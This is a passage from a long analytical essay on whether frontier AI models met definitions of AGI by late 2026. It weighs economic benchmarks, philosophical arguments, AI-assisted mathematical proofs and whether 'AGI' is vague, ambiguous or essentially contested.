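The GDPx scores probably understate what the models can do, since safety filters block some answers in biology and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues chose fields where frontier models would be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. So a score of 19% on GDPx doesn't mean Astra can do 19% of the economy's work.

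The spreadsheet result is closer to ordinary office work, and the scoring is strict because a question counts only if Astra gets it right five times in a row. If Astra had the same chance on every question, a score of 62.5% would mean getting about 91% right on a single attempt. More likely, it gets some questions right every time and others rarely.

Mowshowitz says Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, a weakness these scores may not show. An employee with that weakness would need a lot of supervision, however talented they were.

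On this evidence, frontier models do not yet meet the charter's definition, even if it covers only desk work. They outperform people at a large and growing share of well-specified tasks, but they still need more supervision than the people they would replace. This conclusion is uncertain mainly because so much of the evidence comes from AI research and other elite work. Routine administration makes up far more of the economy, and the models may be considerably better at it.

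### Ten tasks for 2027

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a more concrete test. Brundage bet Marcus that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. The assessments in this table are informal, since the bet has a year left to run.

| Task | Where it seems to stand in December 2026 |
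|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | unclear |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the text | plausible |
| Write short biographies without made-up facts | plausible, but reliability is the difficulty |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | close, given the ARC-AGI-3 results |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | improving, but not clearly reliable |
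| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | not clearly met |
| Write a Pulitzer-caliber book with little or no human help | no good evidence |
| Write an Oscar-caliber screenplay with little or no human help | no good evidence |
| Make a Nobel-caliber discovery with little or no human help | arguable, given the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | close or met |

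On a cautious count, Brundage would have two of the ten, the video games and the proofs, and the scientific discovery is a strong candidate for a third. A generous count would include the discovery and add the novels, biographies, legal briefs and code, for a total of seven. He would still need one more, either the film or one of the two prizewinning works, and the judges may struggle to agree on those.

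Marcus still uses the film task. In his reply to METR's graph, he argued that a 16-hour horizon in software does not show that a model can, for example, discuss an unseen two-hour film.

As a test of the charter's definition, the list includes tasks that are too hard and covers too few kinds of work. Hardly any working person could write a Pulitzer-caliber book, so a system could outperform most people at most jobs and still fail that task. A system that did all ten tasks might still be unable to run a payroll department. The bet instead tests whether AI can match exceptional people at a few kinds of intellectual work.

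### Output, cost and adoption

If models outperformed people at most work, it should show in what firms produce. So far, AI's effect on output is visible but much smaller than its effect on activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

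A 180% increase in coding activity could lead to only 30% more releases. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and the rest goes into deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total effort per release falls by 23%, so the same team can put out 30% more releases. This example is simplified, since coding activity is not the same as speed and 180% is the top of the range. But it shows why a system can be far better than people at one part of a job without making the whole job much faster.

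METR has also begun to measure directly how much models help people. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This speedup is valuable, but it comes from helping a person, and the charter describes autonomous performance.

Critics often object to judging AGI by its economic effects because those effects also depend on cost and adoption. Kan and colleagues observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October, and the top tenth spent at least $23,000, which few other employers would pay. Prices also vary widely between similar systems. OpenAI reports that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on one test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. That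 lower cost might lead employers to adopt Astra for far more jobs than Fable, even though it isn't twenty times as intelligent.

Adoption is slow for reasons unrelated to the model. A hospital may need years to approve a tool that worked on the first day, and a law may require a human signature. Even a system that outperformed everyone at every task would have had no effect on employment on the day of its release.

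Defenders of the economic standard reply that effects on work are what society cares about. A government planning for unemployment needs to know whether firms can replace their accountants, and it can't learn that from a model's score on a reasoning test. Economic results are also harder to inflate than benchmark scores, because a company can train a model for a test but can't easily get thousands of customers to pay for bad work.

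Both sides have a point, but the charter's wording favors the objection. A system can "outperform" people at a job whether or not anyone has bought it, so economic data are evidence about AGI and not part of its definition. Their weight depends on how long a system has been available and at what price. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the fact that most people still have their jobs is very weak evidence about what it can do. If systems like it were cheap for ten years and employers still hired people for most desk work, the best explanation would be that the systems could not do that work.

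## The argument that AGI is already here, premise by premise

People credit one another with general intelligence regardless of what they earn. Two essays apply that everyday standard to machines to argue that AGI is already here. In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predicted that people would one day recognize that year's chat models as the first true examples of AGI. In 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen reached a similar conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*.

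Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. People attribute it to one another on the basis of broad and deep performance, without requiring perfection, a body or a particular mechanism.
3. Frontier models perform comparably.
4. So, by the same standard, frontier models have general intelligence.

In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely mostly on breadth. They compare the chat models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are far faster and more reliable. They admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but thought that fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would mean building a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also require depth, meaning strong performance within each domain. This partly answers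 the objection from DeepMind's researchers that the models of 2023 did too many things badly.

### Three tiers of evidence and the Turing test

The 2026 essay weighs three increasingly demanding kinds of evidence for general intelligence, rather than drawing a sharp line between systems that have it and systems that lack it. Erika Johnson describes the three kinds in an article for the University of California.

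| Tier | What it requires | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | basic literacy and adequate conversation | met |
| Expert level | gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | met |
| Superhuman level | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not claimed, and not necessary, since few humans manage it |

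The Turing test comes from a 1950 paper in which Alan Turing asked whether a machine could pass as human in a typed conversation. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. According to Johnson, the judges identified actual humans as human much less often.

In a Turing test, a perfect imitation of a person would do only as well as real people. A model that does better has probably picked up what judges look for and supplies more of it than people do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, point out that a much cruder chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had given a similar warning about what they call the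 Chauncey Gardiner effect, after the hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes seriously because he looks the part.

So the 73% is good evidence that judges can no longer identify a frontier model by chatting with it, which is about what the lowest tier requires. It is poor evidence of anything harder, and the 2026 essay's argument would be almost as strong without it.

### Whether people have general intelligence

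Chen and colleagues assume, as they think Turing would have, that humans have general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers this the important step and doubts that Turing would have agreed. Turing defined universality precisely for computers. A universal machine can do whatever any other such machine can do, once it has that machine's program, but it usually works more slowly than the machine it imitates. If intelligence includes responding in good time, a universal machine could be much less intelligent than the specialized machine it imitates.

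A philosophical blog post, *Turing cycles*, objects that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, and that a century of intelligence testing has encouraged people to treat them as one thing. If so, current AI might have human-level intelligence in one sense but not another.

This weakens the argument less than it might seem to. Even if general intelligence is a tangle of abilities, people have it and pocket calculators don't, so one can still ask how much of it a model has. LeCun's view that human intelligence is itself specialized is a similarly limited problem for the argument, because its defenders could replace "general intelligence" with "whatever range of abilities people have".

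The tangle does weaken the final step, from equal performance to an equal verdict. Chen and colleagues observe that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have already provided. That is true, but weak evidence about a stranger is enough only because we know so much about humans in general. When someone passes a law exam, we assume that they can also handle related questions, follow a conversation and remember their clients' names. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves note that this inference is unsafe for a model, because its training may have been tuned to the kinds of question on the exam. Testers therefore have to check many more of a model's abilities one by one to justify the same verdict.

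### Judging intelligence by performance

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, objects to judging intelligence by behavior at all. His example is an enormous look-up table that stores a good answer to everything anyone could type. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

Such a table couldn't exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 pieces, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example is meant to show only that right answers don't *logically* guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, and it is a fair objection to the informal definition that opens the 2026 essay, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. But the essay mostly treats behavior as accumulating evidence, which can be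 strong without being a guarantee. Since no model could store all those answers, it must compute them in some far more compact way. The dispute is about whether that way of computing amounts to intelligence.

Maudlin's other point is harder to answer. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once they learn that many people have spent years making convincing fakes. Salvaggio (2026) similarly argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to use the outward signs of thought to show that language models are intelligent, because engineers built the models to produce those signs.

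But a shopper who has heard about wax fruit should cut the fruit open, not assume it is fake. Models can likewise be given tests that fluent writing alone can't pass. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He is more worried about uses such as consoling a lonely person, where the reader supplies much of the meaning.

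Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar outputs can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen, but that doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Loru and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources, and their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "epistemia" for the replacement of real evaluation with text that sounds plausible.

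In both cases, though, the difference is visible once someone looks at enough behavior. A pigeon fails nearly every other test about people, and a model's misplaced confidence appears in its output. These examples are a good reason to test more widely and to count overconfidence against the models, but they don't show that a system could match people on every kind of task and still lack intelligence.

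Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish empirical from prescriptive criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a system built in a certain way will fail some test, and the prediction can be checked. A prescriptive critic says that even a system that passes must also have been built in the right way. They reject prescriptive criticism, arguing that anyone who finds a test insufficient should improve the test.

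In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that models are less mysterious than humans. He says we have no explanation for human behavior other than intelligence, but engineers already know that models work by predicting text, which he thinks explains their behavior without any need for intelligence. On his view, showing that a machine had general intelligence would require behavior that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for.

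This standard seems too strict. No machine that engineers fully understood could meet it, and if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail it too. "It predicts text" also explains little, because it describes what developers trained the model to do but not how the resulting weights solve a particular problem. Bergen says of the field's success with these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful."

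A related worry comes from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules is not understanding. Ali Hasan points out on Daily Nous that the 2026 essay conflicts with this argument without addressing it, because the essay counts any system as having a model of the world if it can correctly say what would happen in different circumstances. The person in the room could do that too, by following the rulebook. This is a gap in the essay, but it matters only to someone who thinks general intelligence requires understanding beyond what a system can do.

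Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the 2026 essay of redefining AGI. They say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that some people have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores. They are only partly right about the history, since the people who popularized the term set no level of reliability. Still, it is sensible to require robustness in new situations, since a person who could cope only with familiar questions wouldn't seem very intelligent. Adding this requirement makes the standard stricter but still bases it on performance.

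### Bodies and goals

A common objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would attribute intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds the comparison with Hawking unfair. The usual argument that bodies matter is that an intelligent creature has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, and Hawking had a body and did that all his life. This version of the objection is weaker against a model in a harness, which gets plenty of feedback, though hardly any of it is physical. Such a model can run a program, read the error message and try something else.

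Daniel Story raises a consistency problem in the same discussion. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and controlling one's limbs is one of them, then a disembodied alien might be intelligent without having AGI. The essay can't define AGI by human tasks and then dismiss one of them as human bias. "Almost all" allows a few exceptions, but physical skill would be a large exception.

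Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user sets them a task. They compare such a system to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions.

A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers and some engineers, thinks the analogy fails because people believed the oracle had divine purposes of its own. In an open-ended situation, nobody has specified the task, so competence includes working out what is worth doing. A system that can't do this is a versatile tool, and the general intelligence belongs to whoever uses it.

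Another contributor answers that this is largely a product decision. Companies want predictable models, so they avoid building ones that develop their own goals, though researchers have experimented with agents that do. Models that reason at length also seem to set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end.

Wanting something is different from being good at deciding what to do. A clerk who spends all day following other people's instructions is no less intelligent for it. But if the same clerk were told to find something useful to do and never managed it, that would count against their intelligence. Users can give models this kind of instruction too, and models seem to carry it out badly, judging by the useless evaluations they designed for METR. So the objection from agency points to a real weakness in performance, which testers can measure without deciding whether a model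 wants anything.

### Whether the performance is comparable

The critics have more direct evidence against the remaining claim, that models perform about as well as people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They cite Gu and colleagues' (2025) study of medical AI, in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. If a medical student could name the disease without seeing the scan, an examiner would suspect that the student had memorized the exam. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks cover only some of what general intelligence needs, so rising scores cannot show that a system has the rest.

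Some of the critics' other evidence is already out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, but METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. A contributor to Leiter Reports cited accuracy of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that forecast depends partly on adoption.

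Their point about human direction has held up better. They say people still have to formulate the task, judge the result and correct the mistakes. An employee also needs some of this direction, but usually needs less each month.

A contributor to Leiter Reports also objects that comparing models with humans is unfair, because no human has a model's memory, data or supply of energy. He likens the claim that AGI has arrived to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that "we achieved flight". Chen and colleagues answer a similar complaint, about how much data models need, by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. This reply works if intelligence means present ability, but someone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning has no reason to be persuaded.

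### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether models merely repeat answers they have seen, because nobody has written the answers down. In early 2026 the evidence was modest. Models had solved a few of the thousands of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted these results, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that they came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

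This was a reasonable judgment at the time. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports similarly said that the right expert could easily have found its AI-generated solutions, and that several earlier "new" solutions had turned out to be in the literature already. As late as April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single result was a world-beating breakthrough.

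On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the disproof the first historically significant proof from an AI model and noted that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

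By August, obscurity was no longer a plausible explanation. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists some of ten more problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved. One was to work out what happens to players' chances in a quantum game when they have to win many copies of it at once. Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years on that problem as a graduate student, wrote of several others in the batch, "I feel their importance in my bones" (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, 2026).

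OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the company released 706 results at once on October 6, an event that mathematicians now call "The Drop". A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open questions in theoretical computer science, came out the same day. Many optimization problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. Aaronson's later post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction, which is difficult to explain as mere recombination.

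In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) responded that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure, its failure rate or its training data. He thought the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software and artificial data "with no generality whatsoever".

Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized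 Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions and which Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, considers vastly more important.

In March, Tao had said mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Nobody knows yet whether this proof contains a new type of mathematics. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell whether the proof is a deep conceptual advance or a very skillful use of existing techniques.

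In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. He used software to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. The sorting is rough, and Zador stresses that he isn't a mathematician. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, a search through far more possibilities than any person could examine.

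If Zador is right, the critics could still call the proof recombination, but the word would then cover the solution to the most famous problem in mathematics, which people had failed to solve for 167 years with many of the same ingredients available. Most human proofs also combine known techniques, so a standard that excludes this one would exclude nearly every working mathematician. In February, another contributor to Leiter Reports had argued that language models can only fill in gaps between things they have seen, and that there was no reason to expect things like original proofs from them, a prediction that has since failed.

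These mathematical results surely reach the superhuman tier, but it is less clear that a model reached it alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge and supplied key steps. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, wrote its rules before anyone expected such a collaboration and hasn't decided whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes more generally that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The model was also internal rather than a product on sale, as was the one behind OpenAI's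 Navier–Stokes proof.

A superhuman result in one field also isn't evidence of breadth. AlphaFold outdid every biologist at predicting protein structures but remained narrow. The proofs do establish that models can produce correct and important work that was in no training set, so cheating on benchmarks can't fully explain their success. They don't resolve ARC Prize's doubt about subjects where answers can't be checked exactly. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) gives curing cancer as an example, because results there are slow or messy. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

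### Failures that a person might share

After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported LeCun's reply that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still couldn't drive a car unaided anywhere, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice. Other users answered that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars were carrying paying passengers.

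LeCun was arguing about superintelligence, but people often make the same complaint about AGI, where it is weak. Plenty of people can't drive, and nobody doubts their general intelligence. If the claim that AGI is already here means that models meet the standard people apply to one another, then for each remaining failure we should ask whether a person who failed in the same way would still count as generally intelligent.

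Models still make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert their mistakes with confidence. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that models' mistakes are of a different type. Another commenter there adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge runs out, and that one could check this against their actual errors. He thinks a model's errors are completely unpredictable by comparison. "Completely" is probably too strong, but the study of news sources found a difference of this kind. Even so, a person who never knew when they were guessing would seem unreliable more than unintelligent, and their employer would learn to check their work.

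Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, points to another failure. He says law professors have found in their research that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. In his view, judges sometimes rely on policy or political considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions doesn't learn about these considerations. A contributor replied that this looks like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant lawyer new to the country would make the same mistake. But the lawyer would learn the unwritten considerations after a few years in the courts, while a model with fixed weights could rely only on its notes.

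Language models' failure to retain what they learn resembles amnesia. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, extends the comparison to other neurological deficits, such as blindness that the patient is unaware of. He doesn't think any of these deficits rules out general intelligence.

Most of these failures, taken separately, wouldn't count against a person's general intelligence. Hawking could be intelligent without movement, a patient with amnesia without new memories, and an overconfident colleague without much sense of their own limits. But these are three different people, and few people, if any, lack all of these abilities at once. A system that lacks all three may not be generally intelligent, even if a person who lacks only one of them is.

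How much these deficits weaken the argument depends on which abilities remain. A person with a frontier model's deficits could still converse about nearly anything, reason through new problems, learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon and prove theorems. Most people who met them would probably call them generally intelligent. Within a week, they would also notice that this person could not be put in charge of anything that required remembering earlier events.

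## Whether the question has a single answer

Two people could agree about every strength and weakness of GPT-6 Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The term "AGI" may be vague, so that some systems clearly qualify, some clearly don't, and others are borderline. It may be ambiguous, with several different definitions. Or it may be essentially contested, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept whose proper use people keep arguing over because applying it involves a value judgment. The usefulness of further evidence about the models depends on which of these is true.

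### A blurred border or several meanings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who might be obese. His mother can't tell by looking, but she can calculate his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive she can try other measures. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle whether he is obese.

Researchers can still investigate most doubts about frontier models by taking more measurements, such as running the Hendrycks tests on the 2026 models. But suppose they had measured everything and found that a system needed slightly more supervision than "highly autonomous" suggests. No further test would show whether it met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because the phrase sets no exact limit on supervision.

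Vagueness also means that AGI could arrive without a specific arrival date, just as no single birthday marks the end of childhood. Brockman's remark that AGI came in bits and pieces fits this well. But if Astra is an absolute borderline case, then according to the encyclopedia both sides should become agnostic, since neither has grounds for a firm belief.

Some questions sound unanswerable but have answers, so it is easy to give up on them too early. A snake's tail, for example, has a definite beginning, where the ribs end. Whether a machine learns as efficiently as a person may once have seemed just as hard to answer, but ARC Prize now measures one version of it by counting moves in a game.

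Ambiguity is a different problem from vagueness. "Child" can mean a person's offspring of any age or a young person. A 50-year-old woman whose mother is alive is a child in the first sense but not the second, and learning more about her won't change that. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which sense they meant. Vagueness is harder to remove, because nobody can make "child" literally mean "under eighteen" just by intending it.

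"AGI" has several definitions, and most of them have vague boundaries. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can keep their claim that AGI is already here even though ARC Prize defines the term differently, but they should become less confident in it if they learn that the models are borderline cases under their own definition.

When people use a word in different senses, they can argue without disagreeing about anything else. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers borrows an example from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes around the squirrel depends on whether "going around" means passing north, east, south and west of it, which he does, or passing in front of it, beside it and behind it, which he doesn't. Once people say which sense they mean, they have nothing left to argue about.

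One way to find out whether a dispute is mostly verbal is to ban the disputed word. Without "AGI", Brockman and Walsh would have to talk about what Astra can do. If Brockman accepted Walsh's prediction about eight-year-olds, their dispute would be mostly verbal. If he didn't, they would disagree about what Astra can do, and testers could look for tasks that a child can do and Astra can't.

People can share a definition of AGI and still disagree about whether a model meets it. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In January 2026 Cotra rejected the claim in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Both had the wording of OpenAI's charter, so they must have disagreed about the model or about how to read phrases such as "most economically valuable work". Evidence could settle a disagreement about the model, but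 it would help much less with one about the wording.

### Whether AGI is essentially contested

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a championship in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and others for height or spin. There are no points or judges, and "the champions" are whoever plays the game best. Each team's supporters call their own team the champions. They know the others use different standards, and they keep arguing because they think their own standard is right.

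Gallie thought that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work this way. One person may judge a democracy mainly by whether voters can remove the government, another by whether everyone has an equal chance of holding office, and a third by how actively citizens take part. He gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind.

1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
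3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and understands something of their standards.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that competition between the uses helps to sustain or improve the achievement.

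AGI meets the first five conditions fairly well. Calling a system AGI is high praise, and people disagree about how to rank breadth, learning and autonomous work. The human mind is the obvious candidate for the original example, although LeCun denies that human intelligence is general. The last condition is harder to judge, because rival definitions have led researchers to build a wider range of tests than any one definition would have, but have also given companies more scores to optimize for.

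The last two conditions separate a contested concept from a confused one. If the teams were playing different games, their argument over the championship would be a mistake. Hendrycks and Chollet seem to me to be playing the same game, since both start from human intelligence but emphasize different parts of it. OpenAI's charter is closer to a different game, because a system could do most paid work without being much like a human mind, and someone could value one of these achievements without caring about the other.

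If AGI is essentially contested, no amount of evidence will bring everyone to the same answer, but Gallie insisted that evidence still matters. In his example, a wavering supporter who sees a rival team play superbly may have good reason to switch, while more committed supporters are only a little shaken. Similarly, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could reasonably change the mind of someone who was unsure whether models can be original, but it gives much less reason to someone who cares most about lasting learning.

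*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) attributes disagreement about AGI to conflicting political, social and ethical values. For example, Johnson told Information Age that the charter's definition puts economic productivity above care, ethical judgment and social knowledge, and asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

A dispute that seems to be about a machine can be about values. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, because they may be negotiating over how to use it. Suppose a park bans vehicles and two officials argue about whether an electric bicycle is one. They may know everything about the bicycle and still disagree about where people should be allowed to ride. Figures on accidents in the park might help them more than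 further facts about the motor. Similarly, people who argue about "AGI" may learn more from what happens when a law or a company uses the word in a certain way than from another benchmark.

### One claim and six approaches

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones (June 2026), is the most systematic comparison of the definitions. It groups them by what they count as achieving AGI and assesses how well each group could serve as a public standard. The five criteria are as follows.

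- Test: could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- Breadth: does the definition require either a range of domains fixed in advance or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for?
- Autonomy: does it make clear whether a system must act on its own?
- Comparison: does it specify the standard or the comparison group precisely?
- Stability: do results stay comparable over time?

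Aguilera Briones then applied each approach to one argument that AGI has arrived, which is that current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks.

| Approach | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
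| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers broadly |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | no, only "Emerging" |
| Profile of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
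| Refusing to set a threshold | low | – | – | – | – | rejects the yes-or-no question |

Of the five approaches that set a threshold, the only one that can support the claim gets the lowest marks. This is less damaging than it looks, partly because Aguilera Briones assembled the performance definition from common phrases without a list of tasks, which lowered some of its marks. A defender could do better by fixing a broad set of tasks in advance. The criteria also suit one purpose, public certification, and the paper acknowledges that someone who wanted an early warning of danger would have reason to accept more false alarms.

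Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone. The paper sets out its rules so others can check the scoring, but it reports no independent scores. Regrouping the definitions into those that reward output and those that reward underlying capacity did not remove the disagreement. The paper rightly calls this a limited check, since the same person did the regrouping.

The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is now badly out of date. The "no" under the efficient-learning definition relied on low ARC-AGI-2 scores from before the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize still didn't call Astra AGI, so the answer may still be "no", but those low scores are no longer a good reason for it. Evidence is still useful when the term is ambiguous, because new results can change the answer under a given definition.

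The paper's most useful finding is about two uses of the phrase "well-educated adult". In the arrival claim, the phrase is the basis for comparing models with people one task at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to refer to a whole profile of abilities, including long-term memory. The arrival claim therefore sounds as if it meets a demanding standard when it rests on a much easier one, because a model can beat an adult at some tasks without matching the whole profile.

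Aguilera Briones doesn't conclude that the claim is false. Anyone may use a well-educated adult as the comparison for single tasks, as long as they say so. A defender could also argue that requiring human-like memory is too strict, but they have to argue openly for that choice of definition. Chen and colleagues' argument is also stronger than this version of the claim, because they require both breadth and depth. The finding is mainly a reason to be wary of looser claims that list a model's successes and leave the audience to assume it has the adult's other abilities.

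### Arguing about the edge of the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. People argue more about where the region begins as they get closer to it. Someone leaving Chicago doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz is part of it. The question only comes up when they reach Santa Cruz, and even then it is no reason to doubt that San Francisco exists.

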